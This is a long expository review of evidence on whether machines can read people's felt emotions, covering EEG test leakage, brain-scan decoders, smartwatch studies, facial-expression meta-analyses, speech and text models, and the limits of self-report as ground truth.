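Activity in the smiling muscle is also ambiguous. In *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device*, activity in the frowning muscle fell steadily as people's ratings became more positive, but activity in the smiling muscle rose towards both ends of the scale. A grimace could therefore pass for a smile if a system recorded only the smiling muscle. The frowning muscle gives a clearer sign, though the music study found that valence had only a small effect on it. People can also move both muscles on purpose, so a polite smile at an unwanted present will produce a reading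 too.

### EEG and the clip that gives away the answer

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the small voltage changes on the scalp that occur when large groups of brain cells become active together. It tracks changes within milliseconds but shows only roughly where in the brain they start. Published accuracy can be very high, and *A Brain Wave Encodes a Thousand Tokens* (2025) reports 99.84% at sorting recordings from DEAP, a widely used public collection, into high and low valence.

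That figure comes from a test that used the same people's data for training and testing, which can inflate scores for EEG as it can for faces. Researchers usually cut a long recording into short slices, and a network can match slices of the same recording by details such as the exact position of the electrodes. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which accuracy on DEAP ranged from about 50% to 90% depending only on how the researchers divided the data.

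A stricter test, called *leave-one-subject-out*, leaves each person in turn out of training and tests the system on that person. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes it as the most common way to test on new people. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses an illustrative set of EEG-like data from 30 subjects, and reports 97.0% accuracy when slices of data from the same subjects appeared in both training and testing, but 71.0% when each test subject was absent from training. In *Local-Global Feature Fusion for Subject-Independent EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026), a system tested this way was right about 40% of the time across seven emotions, compared with about 14% for guessing.

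Xu and Plataniotis found that even testing a program on people it wasn't trained on can be too easy. In some datasets, researchers decide in advance that a film clip is happy and label every recording made during it "happy", whether or not the viewer was amused. A program that can identify the clip from the recording can then give the right label without detecting any feeling. Testing on new people doesn't prevent this, because they watch the same clips.

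They examined three published programs on a dataset in which 123 people watched 28 clips. They left out the four neutral clips when testing the choice between positive and negative. A simple classifier using one program's internal representation could identify the right clip among the remaining 24 in 58.5% of cases, where chance is about 4%. They then compared accuracy on clips used to train the program's final classifier with accuracy on clips left out of its training, testing on new people in both cases. They also repeated the whole procedure after scrambling the training labels, which should leave nothing to learn.

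| Program | New people, familiar clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

Guessing should give 50%, but with scrambled labels the programs still scored about 60%, because each program's best stage of training was selected using the test data. On new clips, CLISA and DAEST did about as well as they would have with meaningless labels. MSHCL kept most of its accuracy, which suggests that it detected something shared by different pleasant clips. Across all the tests, including harder ones with three or nine categories, the corrected loss from changing the clips ranged from 2 to 44 percentage points. The true loss may be larger, because an earlier stage of each program had already trained on recordings from every clip.

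### Brain scans and implanted electrodes

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity much more precisely. It detects changes in blood oxygen in many thousands of small cubes of tissue. These changes lag a few seconds behind the activity of brain cells. A decoding program learns a weight for each cube and adds up the weighted activity to get a score.

Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, trained such a pattern on 121 people looking at unpleasant pictures and tested it on 61 others. It distinguished strong negative emotion from weak with 93.5% accuracy and negative emotion from physical pain with 92% accuracy, so it was not just a measure of arousal. The pattern was spread over many parts of the brain, and no single system was necessary or sufficient.

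Researchers have been decoding pain itself for longer. *Neuroimaging-based biomarkers for pain* describes a program that separated painful from painless heat with 86.6% accuracy in cross-validation and 74.6% in a separate test sample. Distributed patterns also work best for pain. *A multistudy analysis reveals that evoked pain intensity representation is distributed* combined data from 376 people and found that models spanning several brain systems predicted pain 20% more accurately than any one region or network.

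These programs measure degrees of displeasure, which is easier than placing any feeling on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Bush, Inman and colleagues (2017) attempted the full scale in *Distributed Neural Processing Predictors of Multi-dimensional Properties of Affect*. Their whole-brain patterns from 32 adults reliably predicted the valence and arousal of pictures, even for people left out of the training data. *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching* reports a model of arousal that worked on new people watching new films, but the researchers found no such model for valence. They analysed how activity in different regions rises and falls together, so valence may still be readable from another feature of the scans. Even so, the result fits the pattern in skin and heart measurements, where arousal is much easier to detect than valence.

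As with EEG, a decoder can pick up on the pictures or films people are shown rather than the emotions they feel. *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain* avoided this problem by scanning 21 people at rest and asking them at intervals how they felt. Emotion decoders that matched a person's answer scored higher than those that didn't (p = 0.02). This links the decoders to unprompted feelings, but the result is modest and the sample is small.

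Electrodes inside the brain record a sharper signal than electrodes on the scalp, but surgeons place them only where there is a medical reason to. *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding in patients* describes work with eight people receiving deep brain stimulation, which uses electrical pulses to treat symptoms, for severe depression. They looked at pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures for one second each while electrodes recorded from the subgenual cingulate cortex, an area that surgeons target in depression. The researchers trained decoders on these recordings and hope the work will eventually lead to a stimulator that adjusts itself to the patient's mood. However, a response to a one-second picture is very different from a mood, and eight patients with treatment-resistant depression may not resemble other people.

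### Reverse inference

A scan may show that a brain area becomes active when people enjoy something. If the area is also active in other states, activity there doesn't prove that someone is enjoying something. Psychologists call inferring a mental state from brain activity *reverse inference*.

Suppose a brain area is active in 80% of pleasant moments and 40% of all others, and 30 of every 100 moments are pleasant. In 100 moments, the area will be active in 24 pleasant ones and 28 others. When it is active, the chance that the person feels pleasure is 24 out of 52, or 46%, even though the area is active in most pleasant moments.

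In *Domain-General Neural Effects of Associative Learning and Expectations on Pain*, each of 60 people learned to associate signals with painful heat, an unpleasant salty liquid or a pleasant sugary one. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, became active in anticipation of all three. Activity there might show that a person expects something, but not whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Amygdala activity is also an uncertain sign of fear. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* notes that the amygdala, popularly seen as the brain's fear centre, is involved in fear but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

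Trained patterns are a partial answer because researchers can test them against other states, as Chang and colleagues did with pain. But such a test rules out only the states it includes, so a pattern that distinguishes disgusting pictures from pain might still respond to intense concentration. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* raises another objection, that researchers usually choose the categories first and then pick examples that differ as much as possible. A classifier can succeed on such examples even if feelings in ordinary life don't fall into those categories.

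### From the laboratory to a watch

A system for everyday use would probably depend on a watch or wristband, because people can't go about their day in a scanner. Singh and colleagues tested 16 kinds of model on 19 public collections of skin conductance and pulse recordings. The best F1 score for valence was 0.98 on WESAD, in which 15 people read, watched funny clips, meditated and took a standard stress test. The best score on LAUREATE, which followed 44 people at a university for 13 weeks, was 0.41.

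Part of the difference probably comes from the labels. In WESAD, the task determined the label, and the stressful task was both unpleasant and arousing, so a model could get valence right by detecting arousal. Models scored 0.82 for valence on another dataset, which recorded people walking, running, jumping and lifting a chair, but they may have been detecting exercise more than pleasure. Models trained on labels assigned by task scored at most 0.63 on people's own reports. Results from daily life aren't always poor, however. Models scored 0.94 on data collected from 88 people over five ordinary days, although F1 scores also depend on how common each label is.

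*Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) shows more directly what happens when a wearable is used on a new person. Volunteers wore smartwatches for four weeks and reported several times a day whether they had felt an intense emotion a few minutes earlier. The researchers first trained a network on more than two million unlabelled ten-second stretches of pulse data from 22 people. They then used 3,066 answers from 24 other people to train and test it on intense emotion.

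As a check, the researchers tested whether the network could tell if people were moving or still. It scored 0.87 on people absent from its training data, against 0.49 for random guessing, so the watch data evidently contained useful information. For intense emotion in new people, it scored 0.46, the same as random guessing for that task.

Next, they tested whether a person's own data would help. They kept the second half of each person's days for testing and varied the training data. When the network learned only from other people, it scored 0.44. Adding the person's own earlier days raised this to 0.46. Training on those earlier days alone gave 0.54, a small but statistically significant improvement over the 0.49 from guessing. Other people's data probably outweighed the individual's in the mixed training set.

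Simple differences in resting pulse can't explain the failure on new people, because the researchers had already rescaled each person's signals to that person's own average and spread. Calibration added some information about how each person's pulse changes around the moments they call intense. The test may also have been unusually hard. Another program had triggered many of the questions when the wearer's body seemed to show an intense emotion, so the "no" answers probably included many false alarms. A longer window or extra sensors might do better.

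Even a perfect version of this system would not recognise pleasure, because it would flag both a furious argument and wonderful news. Calibrating a watch for valence would require the wearer to report how pleasant each moment felt, and the watch would then learn to predict those reports, including any errors in them. Kunc and colleagues point out that the way people use the rating scale can also drift. Someone might give the highest possible rating to finding five dollars in the street, then give the same rating to winning the lottery.

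## Do outward signs match what people say they feel?

Outward signs match what people say they feel more often than chance would predict, but the match is often too weak to rely on for any one face or voice. Psychologists still argue about what this means for the theory of emotion, sometimes citing the same figures.

### How often the predicted face appears

Basic emotion theory predicts a particular facial expression for each basic emotion. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that tested these predictions for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Its first meta-analysis included only studies that used Ekman's coding system and looked for the full expression. The average co-occurrence was 0.13, where 1 would mean that the emotion and its predicted expression always occurred together. Including partial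 expressions and other coding systems raised the average to 0.23.

A third meta-analysis tested whether stronger reported emotions went with stronger versions of the predicted expressions. The average correlation was 0.30. Across the analyses, the match was best for disgust and worst for surprise, but results varied considerably between samples. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal".

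Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as a typical effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social behaviour. They were probably referring to the third analysis, since 0.30 would be 1.5 times an average effect of 0.20.

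They also argued that some of the exclusions had made the association look weaker than it is. The main analyses of happiness left out studies of amusement, for example, although amused people smile a lot. The main analyses also left out studies that compared the same person at different moments. Suppose one person grins at everything and another hardly moves their face. If the second is slightly happier today, a comparison between the two will pair the stronger feeling with the weaker smile, even if both smile more when they are happier. Comparing each person only with themselves removes this problem. A program could make the same kind of comparison if it had watched one user for months, but not if it was looking at a stranger.

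Both sides can defend their reading because they apply different standards. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* illustrates this with an imagined trip to an isolated culture. Real correlations between situations and faces fall between 0 and 1, which refutes both the view that they are unrelated and the view that they match perfectly. Each side can therefore refute an extreme version of the other's position.

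An effect can also be large by the standards of social psychology but of little use for judging an individual. Suppose that the intensity of a feeling and the intensity of its expression both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.30. An observer who guesses that people with stronger-than-average expressions have stronger-than-average feelings, and that people with weaker expressions have weaker feelings, will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Witkower and colleagues are justified in calling this a real association, but a machine that relied on it would misjudge about two people in five.

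These meta-analyses tested named emotions, so they may understate how well a face shows pleasure or displeasure. An angry person who clenches their jaw and goes quiet may not show the predicted expression, but an observer could still see that they are displeased.

### The same face in different emotions

The meta-analyses measured how often a feeling comes with its predicted facial expression. A machine has to do the reverse and infer the feeling from the face, which is harder if the same expression also appears with other feelings. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they also found that expressions of the same emotion vary between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation, and that similar facial movements can express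 more than one emotion.

The review carries more weight than a paper from a single laboratory because its five authors came from rival theoretical camps. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, the association commissioned the review, and the authors spent two years examining more than 1,000 studies without knowing whether they could agree. Barrett said afterwards that companies can detect a scowl, but that this is not the same as detecting anger.

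In a later study, researchers looked for the predicted expressions in photographs of professional actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Volunteers rated how far the scenarios evoked each of 13 emotions, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* explains that if each emotion had its own expression, famous actors should scowl only when they portray anger, and always then. Instead, the actors portrayed the same emotion with different expressions, and similar expressions did not reliably go with the same emotion. The researchers then had 842 people judge the faces alone and 845 judge them with the scenarios, and the scenario affected which emotion people saw.

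This is weaker evidence about felt emotion than about portrayed emotion, because the actors were performing and a good actor may avoid the obvious face on purpose. Photographs also don't show the order of the facial movements, which is informative according to appraisal theory. Still, the results are a problem for any program that relies on one standard face per emotion.

### Why machine learning has not settled the dispute

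Some scientists hoped that AI would settle the question by finding patterns that human coders had missed. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports on Barrett's explanation of why this has not happened, and on what researchers lose by sorting feelings into tidy categories. It gives the example of software that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. We cannot check this rating against what the sitter felt, and the software could only divide her expression among the emotions on its list.

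In much of this research, programs learn from examples that researchers have already sorted into named emotions. As with brain scans, a program may learn to tell these groups apart even if feelings don't naturally fall into them.

Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, tested how much such choices matter. An earlier study had reported links between individuals' brain patterns and a group's average ratings of 34 emotions. Westlin and colleagues, who included Barrett, reanalysed its data with fewer assumptions about how the patterns would vary. They found large differences between individuals and did not find the original links. This shows that the original finding depended on the method of analysis, but it doesn't prove that the links are absent, because an analysis that assumes less can also miss a real but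 faint pattern.

*Beyond Valence and Arousal* (Simhon, Meiran and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the other side. The researchers recorded 110 Israeli students with an ordinary camera, a near-infrared camera and a thermal camera, which together can detect visible movements and changes in blood flow and skin temperature. The students watched short clips chosen to evoke disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no particular emotion. When tested on students who weren't in its training data, a program identified the kind of clip about 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers concluded that differences in valence and arousal could not fully explain this success. If so, a face may contain information people can't see about specific emotions.

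Even so, the program identified only 34% of the amusing clips, which the students rated the most pleasant, at an average of 6.57 on a nine-point scale. It did best on the sexual clips, identifying 60% of them, although their average rating was 5.51, barely above the neutral point of 5. The students also all saw the same clips, so the program may have learned something about the clips themselves, as some EEG programs seem to have done.

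### Evidence from different cultures

In Ekman's classic studies, people in Papua New Guinea and people in Western countries usually chose the same emotion for a face, but they chose from a short list. Simhon and colleagues describe more recent studies in which members of indigenous communities could describe faces in their own words. In these studies, people from different cultures did not agree on which emotion a face showed, and the only robust agreement was on valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how calm or activated the person is).

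If the choices are happiness, anger, fear and sadness, a viewer who can tell only that the person looks pleased will choose happiness, which can be enough to produce the earlier result. The newer findings count against universal emotion categories, but they are fairly encouraging for recognising pleasure, because people from very different societies seem to agree roughly on which faces look pleasant. However, this agreement is about what a person appears to feel, and a polite smile could deceive observers everywhere.

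*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* reviewed 21 studies comparing the faces people make and concluded that emotional expressions are largely universal, with some cultural variation. In one study, the faces that 84 athletes made when they won or lost at the 2004 Olympics were similar across countries. In another, American and Japanese babies made the same types of face when an adult held their arms still, though they differed in how quickly they reacted.

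The review also reports clear cultural differences in expression. In an experiment with 50 Japanese and American students, both groups made similar faces at stressful films, but when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles while the Americans kept the same expressions. Among three-year-old girls, European Americans smiled more than either Chinese Americans or girls living in China. Girls whom American families had adopted from China showed more disgust than girls in China did, which suggests that upbringing matters and not just ancestry. Students from Quebec and Gabon also posed some emotions differently.

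The similarity of facial expressions across cultures is weaker evidence that emotions can be read from faces than it first appears. Many of these studies assumed the emotion from the situation, so a shared expression might reflect a shared situation, such as winning in front of a crowd, rather than a shared emotion. In one study, researchers tried to evoke fear and anger separately in 11-month-olds from three countries, but found no clear relationship between emotions and specific facial configurations. People around the world could therefore make the same faces without each face corresponding to a single emotion.

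The film experiment is the most relevant to a machine that has to recognise displeasure, because the Japanese students' outward signs became less informative when someone important was watching. An employer's camera might create the same pressure, which would make its readings less accurate.

### Speakers and their listeners

El-Tawil and colleagues used two collections of speech that allow a more direct test, because both the speakers and outside observers rated valence and arousal. The first contains 273 unscripted monologues averaging about two minutes, and the speakers rated their own feelings after each one. The second contains acted conversations. The actors later watched the recordings and rated themselves in 2,411 short segments.

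The table shows how closely each model's ratings agreed with the speakers' own, measured by CCC. Both models had learned from observers' labels of podcasts, one using the sound and the other the transcripts. A score below zero means the model's ratings and the speakers' tended slightly in opposite directions.

| Agreement with speakers' own ratings | Monologues, rated straight afterwards | Acted conversations, rated on re-watching |
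|---|---|---|
| Observers, valence | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Sound model, valence | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Text model, valence | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Observers, arousal | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Sound model, arousal | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Text model, arousal | 0.08 | 0.34 |

For the monologues, human observers matched the speakers' arousal as poorly as the models did, and on valence they were about level with the text model. Training models to imitate observers better would therefore not help much with these recordings. The acted conversations leave more room for improvement, at least on valence, where observers scored 0.78 and neither model scored much above 0.4.

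El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the self-reports probably explains why speakers and observers agreed much more in the second collection. Speakers who rate their feelings right after talking can still draw on sensations nobody else noticed, such as a tight stomach when their voice was steady. Speakers who rate their feelings later from a recording have partly forgotten the original feeling, so they rely more on what they see and hear, which is much the same evidence an observer has.

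The actors were also trying to make emotions visible, and they rated segments of about four seconds instead of whole monologues, so timing is not the only difference. The later self-reports agree better with observers, but they might be less accurate about what the person felt at the time.

To try to improve the scores, the researchers trained the models further on the actors' self-reported ratings and tested them again on the monologues. The text model's score for valence rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34, but the sound model's fell from 0.26 to 0.04, probably because it had learned cues from acted speech that ordinary speakers don't use. No model in any of the tests scored above 0.13 for the speakers' arousal in whole monologues.

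### When the subject matters to the speaker

The models did much better on valence when people were talking about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues used gpt-oss-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to score each passage from 1 to 5 for personal significance. The researchers told it to consider, for instance, whether the event was real or hypothetical and whether it concerned the speaker or somebody else. The same model also estimated valence. At level 5, its estimates scored 0.8 against the speakers' own ratings for the monologues and 0.7 for the acted conversations. At level 4, the scores were 0.49 and 0.65. At levels 1 and 2, they fell to nearly zero for the monologues and about 0.25 for the conversations.

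They explain this with appraisal theory. Someone describing a parent's illness probably has strong feelings and a reason to express them. But someone discussing a stranger's holiday may be bored, hungry or pleased about something else, so it is hard to tell their mood from their words.

There are reasons for caution about the 0.8. The language model that scored the passages for significance also made the best valence estimates, and it may have given high significance scores to passages it found easy to interpret. The researchers checked a random tenth of these scores for obvious errors and recommend that experts do the labelling in future. The model also used no observers' labels from this study, so it did not achieve the 0.8 by learning from observers. However, the performance of a text model trained only on the observer-labelled podcasts was not statistically distinguishable from its performance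 on the most significant monologues.

The significant passages may also have been easier because they were more extreme. News that matters tends to be very good or very bad, and a wide spread of feelings makes a high CCC easier to get. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence (0.01 for the monologues and −0.14 for the conversations), but this doesn't rule out the problem, because very happy and very unhappy passages could both have scored high on significance and cancelled out in an ordinary correlation. The groups were also small, with 273 monologues split across five levels, or about 55 per level on average.

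If the result holds up, it is good news for a system meant to notice when something important has gone well or badly for someone. But the system's average score on all speech would be a poor guide to when to trust it. The system would need to recognise when a subject matters to the speaker, and decline to guess when it doesn't.

### Writers and their readers

Written posts show a similar gap between authors and readers. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 123 social media users in the United States supplied 729 of their own posts from the past year and ticked every emotion they thought each post expressed. Six other people labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also labelled the posts.

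The language models had an F1 score of 0.40 against the authors' labels, compared with 0.32 for similar readers and 0.28 for dissimilar readers. The difference between the two groups of readers was statistically significant, so shared background seems to help a little. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better.

The models did better than human readers because they found more of the emotions. On average across the emotions, they found 50% of the cases that authors had marked, while similar readers found 29%. Individual labels from the two groups were equally likely to be right, with the author agreeing only 38% of the time. Similar readers matched or beat the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Everyone had trouble with relief, which is pleasant but usually makes sense only to a reader who knows what the author had been worried about.

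These figures probably overstate how well third parties recognise felt emotion. The writers reported what they thought their posts expressed, sometimes months after writing them, and readers should find this easier to match than what the writers felt at the time. On the other hand, choosing among 28 labels is harder than judging whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. A reader who chooses "joy" when the writer chose "gratitude" is marked wrong on this test but has still recognised a pleasant emotion.

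### Two weeks of telling a machine about one's day

The best match with self-reports in everyday life comes from a system that people talk to about their experiences. In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a conversational agent that 19 adults used for two weeks. In each session, the user described an event and rated their own valence, arousal and dominance on nine-point scales. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same three ratings from the description. The system hid these estimates from users so they could not influence the self-reports.

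Over 1,093 sessions, the agent's valence estimates correlated at 0.68 with the users' ratings and were off by 1.2 points on average. This correlation is not directly comparable with El-Tawil and colleagues' CCCs. The correlation for arousal was only 0.24. The agent converted any speech to text before making its estimates, so it could not use tone of voice. Users said that it often recognised the direction of a feeling but misjudged its strength. One complained that it treated emotions as "way too extreme", and another said that venting was different from really being angry.

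The agent followed reasoning steps based on appraisal theory, but these contributed little to its accuracy on valence. In a later comparison using the same descriptions, a word list reached a correlation of 0.32, the language model without the appraisal steps 0.64, and the full system 0.68. Most of the improvement over the word list therefore came from the model's understanding of what had happened to the person.

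Quan and colleagues also split the scale in two, counting ratings of 1 to 5 as low and 6 to 9 as high. The agent put 78% of sessions on the same side as the user, compared with 52% expected by chance, and about 240 sessions on the wrong side. Some of these may be small errors near the middle of the scale, since the low half includes the neutral rating of 5, but a system that has to tell pleasure from displeasure will often have to judge feelings close to neutral.

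The conditions favoured the agent. Users chose what to tell it and presumably wanted it to understand. It had information about each user from an initial interview, one earlier event with that user's ratings as a guide, and a short memory of later sessions. At least one user learned to state emotions explicitly. The users were also young, averaging 25, and mostly familiar with AI. The correlation also pools everyone's sessions, so part of it could have come from the agent distinguishing usually cheerful users from others.

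The users also could not tell how accurate the agent was. After each session, they rated how well it had understood them, and these ratings were almost unrelated to the size of its numerical errors. The users were judging the conversation, and they gave a lot of weight to follow-up questions and sympathetic acknowledgement. A person's sense that a machine understands them is therefore poor evidence that it has read their feelings correctly.

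### When valence can be read

The strongest results for valence come from people describing events that matter to them, with little reason to hide their feelings from the listener. From their words, a language model can estimate fairly well whether the feeling is pleasant, perhaps about as well as a human listener can. Arousal is much harder to judge from words, and hearing the voice did not help in the unscripted monologues.

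Pleasure and displeasure are much easier to recognise when people describe their situation. Someone who writes that they failed an exam after months of study has come close to reporting the feeling, and the model only has to score how pleasant or unpleasant it is. A machine would add most where people don't give such an account, for instance because they are being polite, are afraid of the person watching, or haven't noticed their own mood. In those cases, a stranger's face supports only a weak guess, talk about unimportant things may reveal almost nothing about the speaker's feelings, and the presence of an observer can change the signs.

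PAIR's users volunteered their stories, and the Olympic athletes had little reason to hide how they felt about winning. A harder and more useful test would be to follow people through situations where they had reason to hide displeasure, collect their ratings privately, and check whether a system could still identify the unpleasant moments.

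## What counts as the true answer when a feeling is private?

Marking a system against people's private ratings treats those ratings as the *ground truth*, meaning the correct answers. Self-report is the usual standard for felt emotion because nobody is normally better placed than the person having the feeling to judge whether it is pleasant. Other measures depend on self-report too. Researchers know that the frowning muscle relaxes with pleasure only because they compared its activity with what people said they felt. But people's reports can be wrong, and a system that identifies the feeling correctly will then be marked wrong.

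### How people remember pain

Many self-reports describe a feeling that is already over. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested how well such memories reflect the original experience. They had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, repeated this and then added 30 seconds in which the water warmed by about one degree but stayed painful. The students rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 with a dial as the trials went on. Average discomfort at 60 seconds was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, where it then fell by 2.65 over the extra 30 seconds.

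The students then chose which trial to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 chose it. Among the 21 whose discomfort had eased by at least two points, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. Most had not lost track of time, although six thought the long trial was the shorter one. The dial doesn't explain the choice either, since 24 of 37 people chose the long trial when the experiment was repeated without the dial.

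Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the *peak-end rule*, which holds that people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In an earlier experiment, people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. They thought the sequence 2, 5, 8 was much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The average of the peak and the end falls from 8 in the first sequence to 6 in the second, but the average of all the ratings also falls, from 5 to 4.75. Only the total rises, from 15 to 19. The example therefore shows that people don't add up the moments, but they could be averaging all the ratings rather than relying on the peak and the end.

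Later research supports the claim that duration matters little more firmly than it supports a special role for peaks and ends. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 results and found that peaks and ends were strongly related to later evaluations (r = 0.58), but the overall average did about as well. Duration had almost no effect. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film with both happy and violent scenes. The students' average feeling predicted their memories better than the peak or the end. In *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) review studies in which averages also worked better for whole days and for holidays.

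Doctors have tried to use this effect. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or one that ended with the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes, which hurt less than the rest of the procedure. The patients rated their pain every minute. Those with the gentler ending reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). More of them also came back for another colonoscopy (53% against 48%), but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical histories and findings. Patients' memories of the procedure correlated at 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with their worst pain, 0.33 with their final pain and only 0.10 with its duration.

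If a machine had measured the students' discomfort perfectly, second by second, and added it up, the total would have been higher for the long trial. Most of the students would still have disagreed that the long trial was worse. Both results could be accurate, because the total measures the discomfort they felt and their answers reflect how they remembered it. A program trained on ratings made at the end of the day therefore learns to predict memories. A rating given at the time is a better standard for whether someone feels pleasure now, although frequent questions may interrupt the feeling.

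### Different uses of the same scale

Even a prompt and honest rating depends on how the person uses the numbers. The top of the colonoscopy scale was "extreme pain", and a patient who has had kidney stones may have a very different idea of extreme pain from one who has hardly been ill. Two patients could feel the same pain, and one could rate it 4 and the other 7. The smartwatch study also warned that the same person's use of the scale can drift.

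Redelmeier and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking patients to rank the colonoscopy against seven other unpleasant experiences, such as an average visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu. A ranking avoids abstract numbers, but how unpleasant the dentist or flu is varies from person to person. The gentler ending improved the ranking as well as the rating, so at least that result didn't depend only on how patients used the rating scale.

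Researchers can also compare each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. This removes the error when someone always rates two points too high, but it can't show whether one person is happier than another. Some researchers also adjust for the spread of each person's ratings, so that someone who only uses 4 to 6 counts the same as someone who uses 1 to 9. This adjustment is right if the two people feel equally strongly but use the scale differently. If the first person has milder feelings, it introduces an error by making those feelings look as strong as the second person's.

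### Can people be wrong about a present feeling?

People may misjudge what they are feeling even when asked carefully and in the moment. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that they often do. He asks whether joy always has the same felt core or is sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut, and whether people always feel anger when they are angry. Most of us have had these emotions many times but can't answer with confidence. If introspection gave a clear view of experience, he argues, such questions should be about as easy to answer as how many wheels a car has.

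He also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none, but concludes that she is right and that she reads his face better than he introspects. He suspects that people are similarly bad at knowing what gives them pleasure, for example whether they really enjoy Christmas or are happier weeding than eating out with their families.

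One reply is that the hard questions are about the structure of an experience, and people could be unsure about that but still know whether it feels good or bad. Someone with a toothache may be unable to say where the pain stops but still know that it is unpleasant. Schwitzgebel accepts that some judgements about experience are hard to get wrong, such as that one is having an experience of red, though he thinks they are no more secure than equally obvious judgements about the outside world. Strong pleasure and displeasure may also be hard to get wrong.

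A different objection to the dishes example is that Schwitzgebel's wife may have correctly detected a disposition to snap at people, with no felt anger behind it yet. Schwitzgebel considers this and doubts that every mistake about emotion could be about something unfelt. But to show that a particular report of a *felt* emotion was wrong, we need other evidence of what the person felt, and here that evidence is his wife's reading of his face. Other people's readings are often poor, as the comparisons of speakers with their listeners showed. The example makes error plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

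*On the Unreliability of Introspection*, a response to a later book by Schwitzgebel, describes his thesis as covering both ignorance and error. Rating scales tend to turn ignorance into error. A person who is unsure how they feel must still choose a number on a form with nine boxes, and a program then learns from that number as if it were certain. Allowing "I can't tell" as an answer would lose some data, but the remaining labels would probably be more accurate, especially near neutral.

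### How unreliable reports limit a perfect reader

Errors in reports also put a limit on the score that even a perfect reader of feelings can get. Suppose that each report is the true feeling plus a random error. The *reliability* of the reports is the share of their variance, the square of the standard deviation, that comes from real differences in feeling:

reliability = variance of feelings / variance of reports

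If the reports have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.7, the feelings account for 0.7 of the variance and the errors for 0.3. A perfect reader outputs the feeling itself. Because the errors are random, its output varies together with the reports only through the feelings, so their covariance is 0.7. To get the correlation, we divide the covariance by the two standard deviations:

correlation = 0.7 / (√0.7 × 1) = √0.7 ≈ 0.84

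The perfect reader therefore correlates at only 0.84 with the reports. Its CCC would be slightly lower, at 2 × 0.7 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.82, because its ratings are less spread out than the reports. If each person rated the same moment twice with independent errors, averaging the two ratings would halve the error variance to 0.15. This would raise reliability to 0.7 / 0.85 ≈ 0.82 and the highest possible correlation to about 0.91.

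We can also use the calculation in reverse to estimate how well a system tracks the feeling. The conversational agent that 19 adults used for two weeks had a correlation of 0.68 with their valence ratings. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.7, the agent's correlation with the feelings would be 0.68 / 0.84, or about 0.81. But the calculation assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to the users' errors, which is doubtful here. The agent worked from the users' descriptions, so a user who mistook exhaustion for sadness would probably have led the agent to make the same mistake. The true correlation could therefore be well below 0.81.

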